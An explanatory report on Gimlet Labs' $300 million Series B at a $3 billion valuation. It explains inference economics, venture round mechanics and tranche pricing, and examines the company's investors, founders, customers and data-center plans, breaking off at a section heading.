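# Gimlet Labs' $300 million funding round at a $3 billion valuation (September 2026)

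## What is AI inference, and how is a start-up's valuation set?

Gimlet Labs is a San Francisco company that runs artificial intelligence (AI) models across several kinds of computer chip at once. On September 4, 2026, Gimlet Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $300 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, bringing its valuation to $3 billion and its total funding to $392 million. Gimlet's business is inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce answers. Judging the price requires knowing what happens in a data center when someone sends a model a question, and what a $3 billion valuation means for a company whose shares do not trade on any exchange.

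### How a language model answers a request

A token is the smallest unit of text that a language model processes, and it can be a word, part of a word or even a character, according to *How does an LLM work?*, a guide from the AI software company Modular. A person who asks for a summary of a long contract sends the model thousands of tokens and wants a few hundred back.

Inference runs on accelerators, chips designed for AI arithmetic, the most common of which is the graphics processing unit (GPU). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the GPU. The H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has 80 gigabytes of it. Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits on the chip itself and is much faster, but holds much less. A large model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, have to be stored in HBM or spread across a great many SRAM-based chips.

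When a request arrives, the model first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. Every token of the prompt is already available, so the chip can process them all in a single parallel step. The time this takes determines how long the user waits for the first piece of the answer, according to an article in ACM Queue. Prefill also produces intermediate results for each token, called "keys" and "values", which the model uses when it generates later tokens. The system stores them in the key-value (KV) cache so that the chip does not have to compute them again. *KV Cache Implementation Inside vLLM* (Ranganathan, 2026) describes how this works in vLLM, a popular inference program.

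In the next phase, decode, the model writes its answer token by token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to run the model again for every token, fetching the weights and the KV cache from memory each time. *All About Transformer Inference*, a guide from the developers of Google's machine-learning library JAX, describes inference as "two tasks in disguise" because the two phases differ so much.

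Prefill and decode have different bottlenecks because they differ in how many arithmetic operations the chip performs for each byte it reads from memory, a ratio that the Belgian chip research institute imec sets out in *What is your GPU*. With a 2,000-token prompt, a weight that the chip fetches once during prefill can serve all 2,000 tokens, so the speed of the arithmetic is the limit. In decode for a single user, the same fetch serves one token, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time idle and memory speed is the limit.

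Decode also usually takes most of the time. In a worked example from *Inference Arithmetic*, prefill for one request takes 36.6 milliseconds, while writing a 1,024-token answer takes about 13 seconds, at 12.75 milliseconds per token.

### Why one machine cannot maximize both speed and volume

Operators measure inference in two ways. Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a whole system produces, often divided by the power it draws. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. (Counting completed requests is less useful, as Modular points out, because a short greeting and a long essay would each count as one.)

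Batching raises throughput but slows each user's answer. Fetching the weights from memory is slow, but if 64 people are waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch them once and use them for all 64, so throughput rises steeply. Each user also has a separate KV cache, though, and the chip must read all of them on every pass, which makes each pass take longer.

*Inference Arithmetic* estimates the time per token by dividing the total size of the weights and all the KV caches, in bytes, by the memory's speed. In its example, the weights take up 69.3 gigabytes, the caches of 64 users take up 16.1 gigabytes, and the memory delivers 6.7 terabytes per second. The table applies the same formula to one user and to 256, assuming the memory has room for all the caches.

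| Users served together | Time per token | Interactivity (tokens per second, each user) | Throughput in decode (tokens per second, all users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 ms | 96 | 96 |
| 64 | 12.75 ms | 78 | about 5,000 |
| 256 | 20 ms | 50 | about 12,800 |

Going from one user to 64 raises throughput about 52-fold, while each user loses less than a fifth of the speed. Quadrupling the number of users again, to 256, raises throughput only about 2.6-fold, and each user loses more than a third of the remaining speed. By then the caches account for nearly half of what the chip has to read, and sharing does not reduce them.

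These figures are upper limits. Real systems reach 20% to 50% of the theoretical peak throughput, according to benchmark results cited in *Inference Arithmetic*, because of software overhead and communication between chips. *Scheduling Bottlenecks* gives a rougher illustration of the same pattern, in which an H100 produces about 30 tokens per second for one request and about 1,500 in total for 64, or roughly 23 each. Memory also limits how many requests a chip can handle at once. If the weights occupy 30 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, at most 50 remain for caches, and a single long request can need several gigabytes. Ten requests that need five gigabytes each would fill the remaining memory.

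Baseten, an inference vendor, notes in *The efficient frontier of LLM inference* that a small batch gives each user a fast answer but makes each token cost more, because an expensive machine produces fewer tokens. Overnight document processing can tolerate big, slow batches, but a programmer waiting for a coding agent, which may call a model dozens of times in sequence, may well pay extra for speed.

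Splitting a model across more GPUs speeds up each token, but the chips then have to exchange results, and every exchange takes a little time however small the message. These delays reduce the speed gained by spending more per token. Without them, operators could keep quadrupling speed for each doubling of the cost per token, according to *Inference Economics of Language Models*, an analysis by the AI research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the achievable speed grows roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so memory eight times as fast would only double the speed.

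Engineers usually plot this trade-off as a curve, with interactivity on one axis and throughput on the other. They test many configurations and discard any that another beats on both measures. The remaining points form the curve, which *Pareto frontier*, an explainer from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes as the efficient boundary. The best point on it depends on the slowest speed that users will accept or the highest cost that the operator will bear. Weinmeister (2026) explains in *Five techniques to reach the efficient frontier of LLM inference* that, on a fixed hardware budget, an operator already on the curve can improve one measure only by giving up some of the other, unless the curve itself moves.

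Gimlet's central claim is that running different parts of a model on different chips gives 5 to 10 times the speed for the same power, or a similar increase in throughput at the same speed (Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing Gimlet's Series B*). This is the company's own figure, and much of the case for its valuation depends on it.

### How a venture round works

A young company that needs more money than it earns can sell part of itself by creating new shares and selling them to investors. It does this in a series of rounds, whose names roughly indicate the company's stage. A glossary by staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), describes the usual pattern. The seed round comes first, often from friends, family and wealthy individuals, and pays for product development and market research. A Series A often supports a company with its first customers and proof that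 its idea works. A Series B, which Gimlet has just raised, commonly pays for scaling up production and finding more customers.

A lead investor normally negotiates the price and main terms with the company, and the other investors rely on that work when they join. Because the price is negotiated, it depends partly on how much money is available to similar companies, and in 2026 there was a great deal. AI companies took a record 61% of all venture dollars in the first quarter, according to *Venture Beacon Q1 2026* (2026), a survey by the law firm Fenwick. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), which covers companies that use Carta's software to track their shares, also shows AI's share above 60%, and Series B valuations rising.

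The valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In an example from the law firm Perkins Coie, a company has 6 million shares, including those set aside for employees, and investors agree to pay $0.50 for each new one. The existing company is therefore worth $3 million, its pre-money valuation. It sells 4 million new shares for $2 million in cash, which brings its post-money valuation to $5 million, spread over 10 million shares. The founders still have their original 4 million shares, but their stake has fallen from two-thirds of the company to 40%, a reduction called dilution. Dilution need not make the founders poorer, because they now own a smaller part of a company with more money.

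Anyone who hears a valuation therefore needs to know whether it includes the new cash. Gimlet Labs gave $3 billion as its "current valuation" and did not specify. If the figure is post-money, the new investors' share is

$300 million ÷ $3,000 million = 10%,

and the company was worth $2.7 billion before the deal. If it is pre-money, the cash comes on top, and the share is

$300 million ÷ ($3,000 million + $300 million) = about 9.1%.

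The phrase "bringing its current valuation to" fits the post-money reading better, though it does not settle the question. For Gimlet, the choice changes the new investors' stake by less than one percentage point, but the gap grows when the investment is larger relative to the valuation. In the SEC staff's example, an investor who puts $250,000 into a company at a "$1 million valuation" gets 20% if that figure is pre-money and 25% if it is post-money.

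Both sums assume that everyone paid the same price, which is no longer a safe assumption. Investors may put in their money in installments, called tranches, and each can have its own valuation. In Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, the deal lawyer Louis Lehot describes a hypothetical lead investor who buys at a $200 million valuation and others who follow at $500 million three to eight weeks later. The venture capital newsletter Newcomer reported a real case in *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*. Starcloud, a start-up planning data centers in space, announced $170 million in funding at a $1.1 billion valuation, but two people familiar with the deal told Newcomer that the lead investor, Benchmark, had bought the first tranche at a $250 million valuation.

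It is hard to tell how common this is. Lehot cites a count of 20 such deals over six to twelve months. One investor told Newcomer that about a quarter of the deals he had seen recently had two prices. That is only his impression, but six other early-stage investors gave similar accounts.

When a round is sold in tranches at different prices, the headline valuation can be well above the average valuation at which investors bought. In an invented example, a company raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, then $200 million at $3 billion. The first group buys 10%, which the second sale dilutes to 9.3%, and the second group buys 6.7%. Together they own 16% for $300 million, which implies an average valuation of about $1.9 billion, though the headline would still be $3 billion. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* reports that Gimlet's round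 had three tranches, so its investors got 10% of the company for their $300 million only if all three had the same price.

### What a private valuation measures

On a stock exchange, many buyers and sellers set the price of a share every day, and the shares are usually all alike. In a venture round a handful of investors buy a minority of the company once, and the shares they buy are usually better than everybody else's. They are preferred stock, which typically carries a liquidation preference, a right to be paid before the holders of common stock if the company is sold or wound up. A "1x" preference returns the original investment first. If Gimlet's new investors held a 1x preference that ranked ahead of all others, and the company later sold for only $300 million, they could take the entire sum while owning about a tenth of the shares. (That is a hypothetical. Gimlet's press release gives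 no terms for the new stock.)

The standard valuation formula multiplies the price of the best shares by the number of all shares, so it ignores the extra rights that some shares carry. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) gives the example of the payments company Square. In October 2014 Square sold 9.7 million new shares, 2.5% of the total, at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares gave a reported valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised the new investors at least $15.46 a share if the company was sold and at least $18.56 if it listed on the stock market, ahead of all other shareholders. Using a model that accounts for those promises, Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the whole company was worth $2.2 billion. Square went public a year later at $9 a share.

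Generous terms for new investors can hide a fall in a company's value. In August 2008, after several failed rocket launches, SpaceX raised money by promising new investors twice their money back. Its reported valuation rose by 36%, but its value in Gornall and Strebulaev's model fell by 67%.

The published version of the study, by Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), found that the reported valuations of 135 American companies, all above $1 billion, were overstated by an average of 48%. Applying the same percentage to Gimlet would be a mistake, because the study's "fair" values come from a model, the companies raised their money before the current AI boom, and the size of the gap depends on each company's contracts. The harshest terms also seem to be unusual at present, since Fenwick found that preferences above 1x remained rare going into 2026. Still, the $3 billion figure is an extrapolation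 from what some investors paid for some of the shares, and the company has not announced any offer to buy all of Gimlet for that amount.

Investors in a company this young are mostly paying for its future business. Gimlet supplies software and also rents out computing capacity through its own cloud, so it is partly comparable to a neocloud, a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It reports billions of dollars in contracted revenue, which customers have agreed to pay but the company has not yet earned or received.

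## What did Gimlet Labs announce in September 2026, and on what terms?

Gimlet's Series B came less than six months after its Series A. The $300 million was more than three times what it had raised before, which was $80 million in the Series A and $12 million earlier. Asgar and colleagues list 17 investors besides the lead, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

In its press release, Gimlet Labs (2026) said it would spend the money on expanding its cloud operations and hiring. SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs nabs $300M for its disaggregated inference platform* (2026) reports that Gimlet wants to add several hundred megawatts of computing capacity (the industry measures data centers by the power they draw). It also reports that the company is developing its own inference server, which has no motherboard and could run outside a data center. Neither account gives a budget for either plan.

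### Who invested

| Kind of investor | Names |
|---|---|
| Venture funds that also backed the Series A | Menlo Ventures, Factory, Eclipse, Prosperity7, Triatomic |
| Other venture and growth funds | Sapphire Ventures, 645 Ventures, Emergence, OnePrime Capital, QuantumLight, Tiger Global Management, Wing Ventures |
| Chip companies | Arm, Samsung Ventures |
| Microsoft's venture fund | M12 |
| Trading firms | Hudson River Trading, XTX Markets |

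All five funds that Gimlet Labs (2026) named in its Series A press release in March also invested in the Series B. This is mildly encouraging, since existing investors usually know more about a company's accounts than new ones do. But existing investors often have a contractual right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage, and declining to invest can suggest a lack of confidence in the company. The announcements also omit how much each investor put in, so any of them could have invested very little.

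Several of the other investors have commercial reasons to be interested in Gimlet. Arm designs processors that Gimlet's software supports, and Samsung makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Hudson River Trading and XTX Markets are algorithmic trading firms that run large computing clusters. Gimlet says one of the three largest cloud companies is a customer but has not named it. The investment by M12, Microsoft's venture fund, does not show that Microsoft is that customer.

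Two of the investors published their reasons for investing. Raghuram, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain a16z's reasons in *Investing in Gimlet*. They argue that demand for inference is growing much faster than anyone can build power plants, data centers and chip factories, so a company that gets more tokens from the same power is in effect adding capacity. Mixing hardware is one way to do this, but it poses both software and physical problems. Cerebras and Nvidia systems, for example, need cooling water at different temperatures. They believe Gimlet's founders are among the few people able to work on the whole problem, from software to cooling.

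Sapphire Ventures' *Backing Gimlet Labs* makes a similar argument and adds that existing GPU fleets often run at only 10% to 50% utilization. If that is right, operators could get much more computing from chips they already own. Sapphire expects several companies to succeed in this market and calls itself a "major investor" in the round.

In their posts, both firms repeat Gimlet's claim of gains of up to 10 times but add no measurements or other evidence for it. In the standard legal notice on its website, a16z says it has not independently verified information from its portfolio companies. Both firms may well have seen test results in private before they invested.

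### Raghu Raghuram's position

Raghu Raghuram, whose name appears first on a16z's post, is a managing partner at the firm and sits on Gimlet's board. He became chief executive of the software company VMware in 2021 and led it through its $69 billion sale to Broadcom in 2023, according to Fortune (2025).

He may also have put his own money into Gimlet before a16z did. Startup Intros, a website that compiles data on funding rounds, lists him as an individual backer of the Series A, along with Lip-Bu Tan, who became Intel's chief executive in 2025. The listing is not very reliable. It dates the announcement to March 1, but Gimlet's press release is dated March 23, and it lists Tim Tully, a partner at Menlo Ventures, as an individual investor. Gimlet's release names no individual backers.

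Raghuram was probably already a managing partner at a16z when he invested in Gimlet. Fortune covered his move to the firm on October 12, 2025, and *What VMware's former CEO says you should prioritize after product-market fit* (Janaskie, 2025), an article on a16z's own site, gives the same month. Gimlet announced its Series A more than five months later. Companies sometimes announce a round well after the money arrives, but the delay would have to be unusually long for him to have invested before joining a16z.

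This matters because the lead investor negotiates the price. A16z's funds benefit from a low price, while existing shareholders gain on paper from a high one. If the listing is right, Raghuram had both interests. Nobody has published the size of his personal stake, and it could be trivial compared with what he stands to earn from a16z's investment. He would also have known the company for longer than most new investors do, which may have helped a16z judge its value. Partners at venture firms often hold personal stakes in start-ups, but a16z's post does not mention an earlier investment by Raghuram or say who at the firm approved the price.

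### Three tranches at undisclosed prices

The Information reported the three tranches in the week after the announcement. The details are behind its paywall, and Gimlet, a16z and Sapphire do not mention tranches in their statements, so the public record does not show the price of each tranche or who bought it. The three prices may have been the same, since investors sometimes pay in installments for reasons other than price, such as waiting for a company to reach a target.

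If the prices did differ, the gap between the headline valuation and the average one could be wider than in the earlier two-tranche example. Suppose a company, again hypothetical, sells $100 million of shares at each of three post-money valuations: $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion.

| Tranche (invented example) | Post-money valuation | Share of company bought | Share left after all three sales | Paper value at $3 billion |
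|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 billion | 10% | 9.2% | $276 million |
| Second | $2 billion | 5% | 4.8% | $145 million |
| Third | $3 billion | 3.3% | 3.3% | $100 million |
| Total | | | 17.4% | $521 million |

(The percentages do not quite add up because of rounding.) The investors end up with about 17.4% of the company for their $300 million, when a single sale at $3 billion would have given them 10%. The average price they paid implies a valuation of

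$300 million ÷ 17.35% = about $1.73 billion.

The buyer of the first tranche has nearly tripled its money on paper by the time the round closes.

In practice, the prices of tranches range from nearly equal to very different. The start-up Serval's valuation rose by $600 million in less than a week, to more than $1 billion, according to The Currency's *The fundraising tactic AI startups are using to juice valuations*. The gap is proportionally smaller at the inference company Baseten. *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round* (Dina, 2026) cites an October 30 Bloomberg report that the company was about to raise some $2 billion in two tranches, one at a $26 billion valuation and the other at $30 billion. If Baseten raises half of the money at each price, the average valuation is about $28.4 billion, only 5% below the headline figure. Gimlet's round had three tranches, but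 that alone doesn't show how much their prices differed.

Louis Lehot, the deal lawyer who wrote about such rounds for Foley & Lardner, thinks a higher second price is defensible when something important has happened in between, such as a big new contract. Gimlet says it has signed billions of dollars in contracts since March, so its price could have risen for that reason while the round was still open. Lehot also describes less substantial motives, since a high valuation helps a start-up recruit engineers and impress customers, and lets the first investors report a gain almost at once. But investors in the next round find out about the lower price and want to know what justified the difference. Lehot says some institutions already refuse to take part in these deals.

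### How far the valuation rose

The Information reported that Gimlet's new valuation was 16 times its last valuation in PitchBook, a database of private companies and their funding, which implies an earlier valuation of about $190 million. According to a summary of Bloomberg's report on the round, Gimlet was valued at about $400 million in its Series A, which would make the increase 7.5-fold. Gimlet did not publish a valuation with its Series A.

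The size of the Series A makes the $400 million valuation more plausible than PitchBook's $190 million, though the higher figure was reported second-hand. If investors put in $80 million at a post-money valuation of $190 million, they took 42% of the company. At $400 million, they took 20%, and Series A investors commonly buy around a fifth. Gimlet already reported annual revenue of at least $10 million, so it had little obvious reason to sell twice as much. Even if PitchBook's figure excludes the new cash, the investors' share would be 30%, which is still high. PitchBook's figure might be an estimate, or might date from before the Series A.

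Either valuation was high for a company at that stage. Gimlet raised more in cash than the $78.7 million post-money valuation of the median start-up on Carta's platform after its Series A in the last quarter of 2025 (Dowd, 2026, *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*).

The increase in the valuation also overstates the gain for earlier shareholders, because the $3 billion probably includes the new investors' own money. Using the pre-money value of $2.7 billion instead, with a Series A at $400 million and no other new shares, the price per share rose

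$2,700 million ÷ $400 million = 6.75 times.

Starting from $190 million, it rose about 14 times. On the same assumptions, Gimlet sold a fifth of the company for $80 million in March and a tenth for $300 million in September. The September fraction would change if the three tranches had different prices. In the invented example above, the investors' average price would be about 4.3 times the $400 million valuation, although the headline increase would still be 7.5 times.

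### Was it part of a frenzy?

In its headline, The Information called the deal a sign of an "AI funding frenzy." One way to test that description is to compare Gimlet's round with others from the same autumn. LangChain, which makes tools for building and running AI agents, also raised $300 million at a $3 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*). Baseten is closer to Gimlet's line of business but much larger.

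| Company | Amount | Valuation | Previous valuation | Time since previous round | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gimlet Labs (announced September 4) | $300 million | $3 billion | about $400 million, or $190 million | 5 months | 7.5 or 16 times |
| Baseten (reported October 30 as planned) | about $2 billion | $26 billion and $30 billion | $13 billion | 4 months | 2 to 2.3 times |
| LangChain (announced November 13) | $300 million | $3 billion | $1.25 billion | about a year | 2.4 times |

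Gimlet's interval between rounds was short, but Baseten was going back to investors even sooner. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, may be quicker still. It reached a valuation of $48 billion in September and was considering another round before the end of the year, according to *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

Gimlet's increase is strikingly large even on the lower estimate, partly because the company started small. A company worth $400 million can multiply its value with a few large contracts, while Baseten would have to add more than $80 billion to match a 7.5-fold rise from $13 billion. But Gimlet's jump is also large compared with the best-known cases of 2025. The coding start-up Cursor went from $2.6 billion at the end of 2024 to $10 billion in June and $29.3 billion in November, according to Fortune's *AI startup valuations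 are doubling and tripling within months* (2025). That is about an 11-fold rise, but it took nearly a year and two steps, each less than fourfold.

LangChain's valuation grew about as much in a year as Baseten's was set to grow in four months. Fireworks AI, which sells inference as Baseten does, had raised $1.5 billion at a $17.5 billion valuation in July. This suggests that investors were most excited about companies that sell inference, but there are too few examples to be sure.

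The wider figures show how much money was chasing a small number of companies. AI "megadeals," a term that usually means rounds of $100 million or more, took 87.5% of all US venture dollars in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data in Fortune (2026). (The lower shares that Fenwick and Carta report for AI come from different sets of deals.)

Gimlet's contracts since March could justify a large increase in its valuation if customers use and pay for the capacity they have ordered. *Gimlet Labs Secures $300M to Scale AI Infrastructure Capacity* (Ticong, 2026) points out that the company has not disclosed how much of the contracted revenue it has already recognized, which leaves outsiders little to go on. "Frenzy" fairly describes how quickly investors were repricing companies like Gimlet, but that speed doesn't establish that they paid too much.

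The other rounds do not show that Gimlet's price was right, either. Companies tend to publicize a round when their valuation has risen, so a comparison of announced deals leaves out many disappointments. The deals are also not fully independent, because Sapphire has backed Gimlet, Baseten and LangChain, and QuantumLight joined both the Gimlet and LangChain rounds. If investors like these are too optimistic about AI infrastructure, they will have raised both Gimlet's valuation and the valuations it is compared with.

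## What is Gimlet Labs, and what does it sell?

Gimlet Labs started in 2023, according to Eclipse, one of its investors, and grew out of a research project at Stanford University. It sells the same technology in two ways. Some customers install Gimlet's software in their own data centers, and others send requests to Gimlet's cloud and pay for the tokens they get back.

### The founders

The five founders are Zain Asgar, Michelle Nguyen, Omid Azizi, Natalie Serrino and James Bartlett. All five worked at Pixie Labs, an earlier start-up that Asgar co-founded. Pixie's software collected data from running programs so that engineers could find faults. The software company New Relic bought Pixie in 2020. According to Menlo Ventures' *Menlo's Investment in Gimlet* (2026), Nguyen designed Pixie's core data system and Azizi designed its data collector. Serrino and Bartlett were founding engineers.

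Asgar, the chief executive, started out in chip design. He said in Cerebral Valley's *Gimlet is Making AI Infrastructure 10X More Powerful* that he joined Nvidia as an undergraduate intern and worked there throughout his doctorate on energy-efficient GPUs. He later joined Google, where his work on image search for phones became Google Lens. He is still an adjunct professor at Stanford.

Asgar also told Cerebral Valley that Pixie had taught him that a 20% improvement is too small to win a sale, because a customer takes a large risk when it lets a start-up run a critical part of its systems. He thinks the product has to be several times better, and the customer's own engineers must be unable or unwilling to copy it quickly. This is sensible, but it also gives Gimlet a strong commercial reason to advertise its product as many times better.

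### From research to the Series A

Gimlet published research before it publicly launched a product. In 2025 Asgar and Sachin Katti, who was then at Stanford and Intel, co-wrote a paper on running AI agents across mixed hardware. That October they and two other founders published a post on Gimlet's blog about running prefill and decode on chips from different makers. They estimated that pairing Nvidia's B200 with Intel's Gaudi 3 could improve total cost of ownership (the cost of buying and running the hardware over its life) 1.7-fold compared with using one maker's chips. They based the estimate on a model, not on measurements from working machines.

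The company launched publicly on October 22, 2025, and announced a $12 million seed round led by the venture firm Factory. It presented itself as the VMware of the AI era, according to Bloomberg's *Intel CEO-Backed Startup Seeks Role as an AI Chip Matchmaker* (2025). In the 2000s, VMware's software let companies get more work out of each server, and Gimlet hoped to do the same for AI chips.

SiliconANGLE (2025) named Intel chief executive Lip-Bu Tan, Dylan Field of the design software company Figma, and Raghu Raghuram as individual investors in the seed round. Raghuram therefore invested earlier than the Startup Intros listing suggests, and probably before he joined a16z, since Fortune covered that move only ten days before Gimlet's launch.

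Gimlet had several connections to Intel by this time. Intel's chief executive owned shares in Gimlet, Katti had co-written its research, and its published cost estimate used an Intel chip. A former Intel executive who had worked with four portfolio companies, including Gimlet, later joined Gimlet. Intel has an interest in software that makes it easier to use chips other than Nvidia's, though Gimlet also works with Nvidia and AMD.

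The $80 million Series A followed on March 23, 2026. Tim Tully, the Menlo Ventures partner behind the investment, had known Asgar since Tully's time at the software company Splunk. Menlo had been looking for a company that could run AI agents, which may chain together dozens of model calls, searches and other steps for one task. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet had about 10 people at the start of 2025 and 29 at the end, and that he expected the number to roughly double within six months.

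### Two ways of selling the same software

The version for customers' own data centers runs on hardware they already own or have ordered. Sacra's *Gimlet Labs*, a profile from a private-company research firm, describes this as a licensing business, while Gimlet charges for its cloud by usage. A cloud customer can give Gimlet a model written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and call it over the internet. Gimlet's software chooses the chips, so the customer doesn't have to write separate code for each one.

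Large customers get a design service as well as a software license. Serrino and the former Intel executive described the process to Sekar and Lyons in a podcast interview, *Gimlet's Cross-Vendor Inference Cloud*. Gimlet starts with the customer's models and its limits on delay, power or throughput. It simulates the work on different combinations of chips and recommends a mix. Then it designs the smallest data center unit, network included, that would work, so that the customer can add copies of it as it grows.

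One interviewer said this sounded almost like consulting. The former Intel executive agreed, despite having insisted earlier in the conversation that Gimlet was offering a ready-made platform, not a team of engineers. The distinction matters for the company's value because a software platform can serve many more customers without many more staff, while a consulting business usually has to keep hiring. Gimlet has not said in its announcements how much of its revenue comes from each.

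Gimlet's cloud business competes with neoclouds. Gimlet's staff told Sekar and Lyons that most neoclouds have given a chipmaker a significant stake in return for hardware, which makes it hard for them to buy from anyone else. They also said the cost of hardware, spread over its useful life, makes up about 70% of a typical neocloud's annual costs. If so, a neocloud with annual costs of $100 million would save $14 million a year by getting its hardware 20% cheaper. Gimlet says it can bargain with several suppliers, and can also charge more because its tokens arrive faster.

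These are a competitor's claims about its rivals, and Gimlet now has two chip companies, Arm and Samsung, as investors, though their stakes may well be too small to influence what it buys. A harder problem is that a neocloud must pay for hardware before it earns anything from it. The former Intel executive said one of Gimlet's businesses could fund the other's capital spending. That would require the software business to produce a lot of spare cash.

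### Who buys it

In the same interview, Gimlet's staff divided customers into three groups. The first is "frontier labs," which develop the most advanced models. The second is sovereign clouds, which provide a country with its own AI infrastructure, often with government money. The third is companies that build applications on AI models and buy tokens in bulk.

| Customer group | Problem | What it buys |
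|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | They want faster answers without losing throughput, and have contracts with several chipmakers | Software for their own data centers, or capacity that Gimlet builds and runs |
| Sovereign clouds | They want several suppliers but lack the engineers to program every chip | Mostly software for their own data centers, and in some cases tokens |
| AI application companies | Tokens cost too much or arrive too slowly | Tokens from Gimlet's cloud |

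Frontier labs have some of the best engineers in the industry, and Gimlet's staff acknowledged that some labs are building similar systems themselves. Others would rather pay Gimlet and put their own engineers on training the next model, since every new chip needs its own code and every later software update means more work. According to the interview, some labs also ask Gimlet to take on the data center and its capital cost, so that they can test a combination of chips before committing to it.

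The attraction for sovereign clouds is partly political, because a country that buys from both Nvidia and AMD still depends on American chip companies. Gimlet says it is talking to chip start-ups in South Korea. A cloud provider can do little with a new chip until someone writes the software for it. If Gimlet writes that software once, it can offer it to every customer, and the chipmaker can reach buyers without opening its own cloud.

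Some application companies have reason to pay for speed because tokens have become so large an expense that they cut into profits as the business grows. Others sell products that need to respond quickly. If a voice assistant has one second to reply, going from 100 to 300 tokens per second lets it generate 300 tokens instead of 100, which may be enough to look something up before it answers. Gimlet's staff named the voice company ElevenLabs, the note-taking company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey as examples of this group, but did not say that any of them was a customer.

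### The two unnamed customers, and OpenAI

In March Gimlet Labs said that its customers included one of the top three frontier labs and one of the top three hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies). It didn't name them or explain how it had ranked them. Gimlet also says in *Announcing Gimlet's Series A Raise* that it runs proprietary frontier models on its own infrastructure. A lab takes a serious risk by allowing this, because anyone who copied the model's weights would have the product of a very expensive training run. If the statement is accurate, at least one lab trusts Gimlet's security a great deal.

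The lab may be OpenAI. In the week the chipmaker Cerebras was due to go public, The Information reported that OpenAI had hired Gimlet to help optimize its models for Cerebras chips. OpenAI uses those chips to run Codex-Spark, a faster version of its coding tool. The report relies on what Asgar "has told people," so the claim comes from Gimlet itself.

Even if the report is correct, it doesn't show that OpenAI used the mixed system that investors are paying for, which splits one model between Cerebras chips and GPUs. Adapting a model to run well on Cerebras chips alone is valuable and difficult, but it is a different task. OpenAI could have hired Gimlet just for its engineers' knowledge of an unusual chip.

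### How much had Gimlet grown by March 2026?

Accounts of the Series A differ on how fast Gimlet's customer base was growing. Gimlet Labs said in its press release that the number had tripled in the five months since launch, while SiliconANGLE (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that it had doubled in four months. AIChief's *Gimlet Labs cracks AI inference bottleneck with elegant approach*, a rewrite of the TechCrunch story, says "more than doubled," which is compatible with tripling. The sources could also have used counts from different dates, since a company that grew from four customers to eight in four months and to twelve in the fifth would fit both accounts.

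None of these accounts includes how many customers Gimlet started with, so the growth rate reveals little. Gimlet mainly looks for very large customers, because smaller ones would not gain enough from its methods. It could have tripled its customer base by signing a handful of contracts, and one of them could account for most of its revenue.

The revenue figure is also unclear. When Gimlet launched in October 2025, it reported "eight-figure revenues," meaning at least $10 million and less than $100 million. The March press release repeats the phrase when describing the launch, but CRN's *AI Inference Software Startup Gimlet Labs Raises $80M In Series A Funding* uses it for the company's revenue as of March. Both could be true, since revenue could have tripled and stayed within that range. But the press release gives no newer figure, and doesn't say whether the original one covered a year,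 a shorter period scaled up to a year, or all the time since the company was founded.

Ten million dollars would still be impressive for a company with fewer than 30 employees, but it is far less than the "billions of dollars in contracted revenue" that Asgar reported in September. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, even $99 million is only about a twentieth of that. The figures are not directly comparable, because the contracts may run for many years, but Gimlet must still have to deliver most of what it has sold.

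### Why a software company builds data centers

Gimlet's software needs different kinds of chips close together, and ordinary data centers are not designed for that. Operators usually fill a hall with near-identical machines to standardize the power supply, cooling and network. Raghuram and colleagues point out that mixed hardware disrupts all three, since some racks hold far more equipment than others and draw power differently. In its Series A post, Gimlet Labs listed unexpected problems, including connecting machines not designed to work together, managing different amounts of heat and "literal plumbing."

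The distance between chips matters most when they have to exchange data often. If one chip handles prefill and another handles decode, the system transfers the KV cache once, before the answer begins. Serrino told Sekar and Lyons that a longer distance may be acceptable for this single transfer. Dividing the work more finely can require an exchange for every token. If each exchange took one millisecond, this would add one second to a 1,000-token answer. Gimlet therefore connects racks of different chips directly over a fast network in the same building.

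There are commercial reasons too. Some labs want another company to bear the capital cost, and application companies have no data centers where they could install Gimlet's software. Capacity is also scarce. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet obtains capacity from other operators and supplies software to help them use theirs, so some of what Gimlet runs may be in other companies' buildings.

In March Asgar spoke of plans for tens of megawatts in the near term, and possibly hundreds. By September the company's stated goal was hundreds of megawatts, and Ticong reported that it had a gigawatt-scale pipeline of data centers. A pipeline usually includes sites that a company is still negotiating or planning, so its size doesn't show how much capacity is running. An article on the *Gimlet Labs* page of Simplify, a job site, notes that the company has not given details of its data center footprint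 and that it was hiring someone to lead facilities operations.

This is a big change for founders whose published biographies mostly cover chips, compilers and distributed software. Asgar told Cerebral Valley that Gimlet's biggest risk was its ability to build and deliver, which he considered the best kind of risk because the company could control it. His claim of control is more plausible for code than for data centers, which also depend on power companies, builders and equipment suppliers.

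Gimlet is developing a server without a motherboard, which would take the company further into hardware. A motherboard is the main circuit board that links a server's processor, memory and other parts. SiliconANGLE does not explain what would replace it, which chips the server would use or when it might go on sale. A server that works outside a data center might let Gimlet add capacity in places that have power but no suitable building.

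### The d-Matrix and Cerebras agreements

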